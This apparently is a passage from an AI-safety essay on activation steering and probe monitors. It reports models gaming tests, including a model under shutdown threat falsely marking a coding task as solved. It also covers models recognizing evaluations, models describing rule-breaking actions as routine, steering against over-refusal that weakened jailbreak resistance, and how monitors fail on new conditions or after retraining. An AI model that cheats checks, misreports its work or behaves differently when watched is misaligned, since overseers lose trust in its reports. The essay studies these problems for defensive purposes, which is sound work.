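Steering would have to prevent 90% of the harm in flagged exchanges to match the last row, and it would still spoil ten times as many harmless replies. Steering could compare better with real figures, but a developer with a good monitor doesn't need to solve the steering problem first.

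### A small experiment on cheating

*Emotion steering moves cheat* (2026) describes a case in which the ability to detect a behavior did not coincide with the ability to stop it. It is an informal post about one small model, Gemma-2-2B, and it carries a notice that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it.

The model played a coding assistant that had failed a test seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. It could keep working honestly or set a variable that falsely marked the task as solved. Without steering, it cheated in 26% of replies. Adding a vector for calm and confidence at layer 17 raised this to 44%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 4%. On a second task, where cheating meant copying a stored answer, adding the vector reduced cheating from 46% to 8%, and subtracting it reduced cheating to 0%. The same vector can therefore affect two forms of cheating differently.

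A vector built from stories about AI agents acting with and without authorization was more consistent. In seven of ten tests, cheating was clearly more common with positive than with negative steering. In the most striking case, negative steering cut cheating from 65% to 20%. The model still completed a harmless control task every time.

The probe's direction did much worse. It came from a classifier that was trained on activations from the model's replies and separated cheating from honest replies well within a given condition. The experimenter subtracted this direction from every token's activation at layer 20, and two Claude models judged how often the model then cheated.

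| Condition | Judged by Sonnet 4.6 | Judged by Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First task, no emotion vector | 80% → 70% | 33% → 33% |
| First task, calm and confident vector | 53% → 57% | 57% → 27% |
| Second task, calm and confident vector | 20% → 27% | 38% → 40% |

The average change in the cheating rate was zero according to one judge and −9 points according to the other, and most of that drop came from a single condition. With only 30 to 50 replies in each condition, even a difference of 20 points could be due to chance. The judges also disagreed about what counted as cheating. Before any subtraction, one found it in 80% of replies on the first task and the other found it in 33%. The earlier figure for the same task was 26%. The experiment can rule out a large, consistent reduction in cheating, but not a modest one.

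Steering with a negative coefficient subtracts a vector, and it reduced cheating. This conflicts with the post's conclusion that adding a direction works and subtracting one does not. The two interventions also differed in layer and in the source of their directions. A simpler explanation is that a direction trained to recognize cheating makes a poor steering vector, as probe weights did in AxBench. Steering with the probe's direction at layer 17 would help test this.

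The same experiment suggests that monitors can fail in conditions they weren't trained on. Another set of probes was trained to predict cheating from the end of the prompt, before the model had replied. Their AUCs were 0.80 to 0.90 on conditions included in training, but 0.49 to 0.52 on new conditions, which is no better than guessing. Apparently, the probes had learned to recognize the condition, which helped them predict cheating in familiar conditions because the model cheated more in some than in others.

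### A side effect that the usual checks missed

Steering can make a model less safe even when it has the effect the developer wants. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé tried to stop four chat models of up to 8 billion parameters from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to make a prop knife for a play.

Most of the five steering methods reduced these unnecessary refusals. The models usually kept their fluency, general knowledge and mathematical ability, and still refused most plainly harmful requests. A developer who stopped testing there would probably have approved the change. But steering made all four models more vulnerable to harmful requests written to get around their safeguards, even when Goyal and Daumé had designed the vectors to preserve refusal of harmful requests.

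The study suggests that a disguised request produces activations close to those of a harmless one, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer the disguised one. The study compared steering only with the unsteered model, so it doesn't establish that steering is worse than a prompt asking for fewer refusals, which might also weaken the safeguards. It does show that a steered model isn't necessarily safe just because it scores well on refusing ordinary harmful requests.

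### Steering in tests before release

Anthropic has used steering mainly to check whether its safety tests can be trusted. If a model behaves well only because it has recognized a test, the results are little help in predicting how it will behave with real users. Telling the model in a prompt that it is not being tested is a poor solution, because it raises the possibility of a test. Steering can instead weaken the model's internal representation of being tested.

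Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, repeating several evaluations under steering, including automated behavioral audits, tests for deception and sycophancy, and a test of biology knowledge. According to the main result, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, steering modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the ordinary tests suggested. Or considering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case steering had weakened a useful defense.

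These tests are reliable only if the steering works. According to thezvi, steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had much less effect on its unstated awareness. If so, the model may have recognized the tests even under steering, and the small changes elsewhere are weak evidence that it would behave the same in real use. Capability testing has the same problem because a weak intervention can make a real effect look small.

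Anthropic used the method again on Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, also reports that steering against representations of being graded changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. The card also describes reading the model's activations, which indicated that the model represented reckless or destructive actions as transgressions while carrying them out for a user.

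In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described a more elaborate way of reading activations. A Claude-based investigator used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description, to look for things the model represented but did not say. It found cases where the model had apparently represented an action as against the rules but described it as routine. Anthropic used this method to check its behavioral tests, not to correct the model, and didn't consider these cases signs of significant misalignment.

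Monitoring can show that a model recognizes a test without showing what it would have done if it hadn't. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Finding out requires an intervention, such as running the same audits with the awareness reduced and measuring how much of it remains.

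Anthropic also planned to use steering in a released product. *10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card for Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5. The card listed steering vectors among the methods Anthropic might use, without telling the user, to make the model less useful for developing rival frontier models. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi), Anthropic dropped the hidden safeguards within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction and now openly passes such requests to an older model. This doesn't show whether the vectors worked, but the replacement is another system that detects a request and then responds without steering.

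### The case for steering

Steering can still be useful for safety. Its strength is easy to adjust, so a developer can accept a smaller effect in exchange for fewer side effects, as Raj did by setting limits on how much ability the model could lose. Rewriting a prompt doesn't allow this kind of adjustment. Some vectors also keep working after much further training, as OLMo's early sycophancy vector did, though its earliest evil vector barely did.

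A steering vector too weak to serve as the only safeguard can still help when combined with others. If a filter misses 10% of harmful requests and steering prevents the harm in 60% of those, 4% of harmful requests succeed instead of 10%.

That calculation assumes that steering works as well on the requests the filter misses as on others. This is doubtful if the filter is a probe on the same model, because a request that produces misleading activations could get past both. Pairing an internal method with an external one is probably safer. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers. These results support pairing internal and external methods in general, but they concern detection,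 so they don't show that steering and an external filter fail on different requests.

### What to check before relying on it

A developer should first compare steering with the alternatives, including a good prompt and blocking the request, at the same level of side effects. The comparison should cover individual inputs as well as the average, since a vector can reduce unsafe behavior overall while increasing it on a third of inputs. For a safety measure, the inputs that get worse may matter more than the average.

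The test inputs also need to differ from the ones used to build the probe or vector. Leaving out whole kinds of input exposed the problem with the cheating probes, which holding out random examples would not have done because those examples came from familiar conditions. Useful test inputs include much longer prompts, conversations with many turns, other languages and deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards. Replies should be long enough to reveal late failures, since Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrected itself partway through a reply while the steering vector was still active.

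Every check applies to one set of weights, so the developer has to repeat it after further training. A monitor can fail even if it still separates harmful from harmless requests as well as before. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 for harmful requests, −2 for harmless ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the probe flags scores above 0, it catches about 98% of harmful requests. If further training then lowers every score by 3, it catches only about 16%. The AUC is still 0.998 because the ranking hasn't changed, so a developer who rechecked only the AUC would miss the failure.

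A gap between reading and control could also eventually matter for monitoring. If a probe reads a trace of the input that the model doesn't use, further training could remove the trace without changing the behavior. The monitor would then stop working while the unsafe behavior remained. A signal that the behavior depends on should be harder to lose this way, which is a reason to test for that dependence, though finding it wouldn't guarantee that the monitor keeps working.

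Building a new vector after training may not be enough to steer a model. After OLMo's training on example dialogues, even a newly built impoliteness vector had no clear effect. Later training can also make analyses of a model's internals out of date. Anthropic's September analysis of Mythos 5.1 used only activations from an early snapshot, so its findings apply to the released model only to the extent that later training did not change the relevant representations.

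A developer could keep a fixed set of test inputs and run it on every new version of the model before release. The developer would record how many harmful requests the monitor catches at the threshold used in deployment, how much steering changes the behavior, and what damage steering does. If the monitor gets worse, resetting the threshold or retraining the probe may be enough. If steering gets worse and a new vector doesn't restore it, the developer needs another safeguard before releasing that version.
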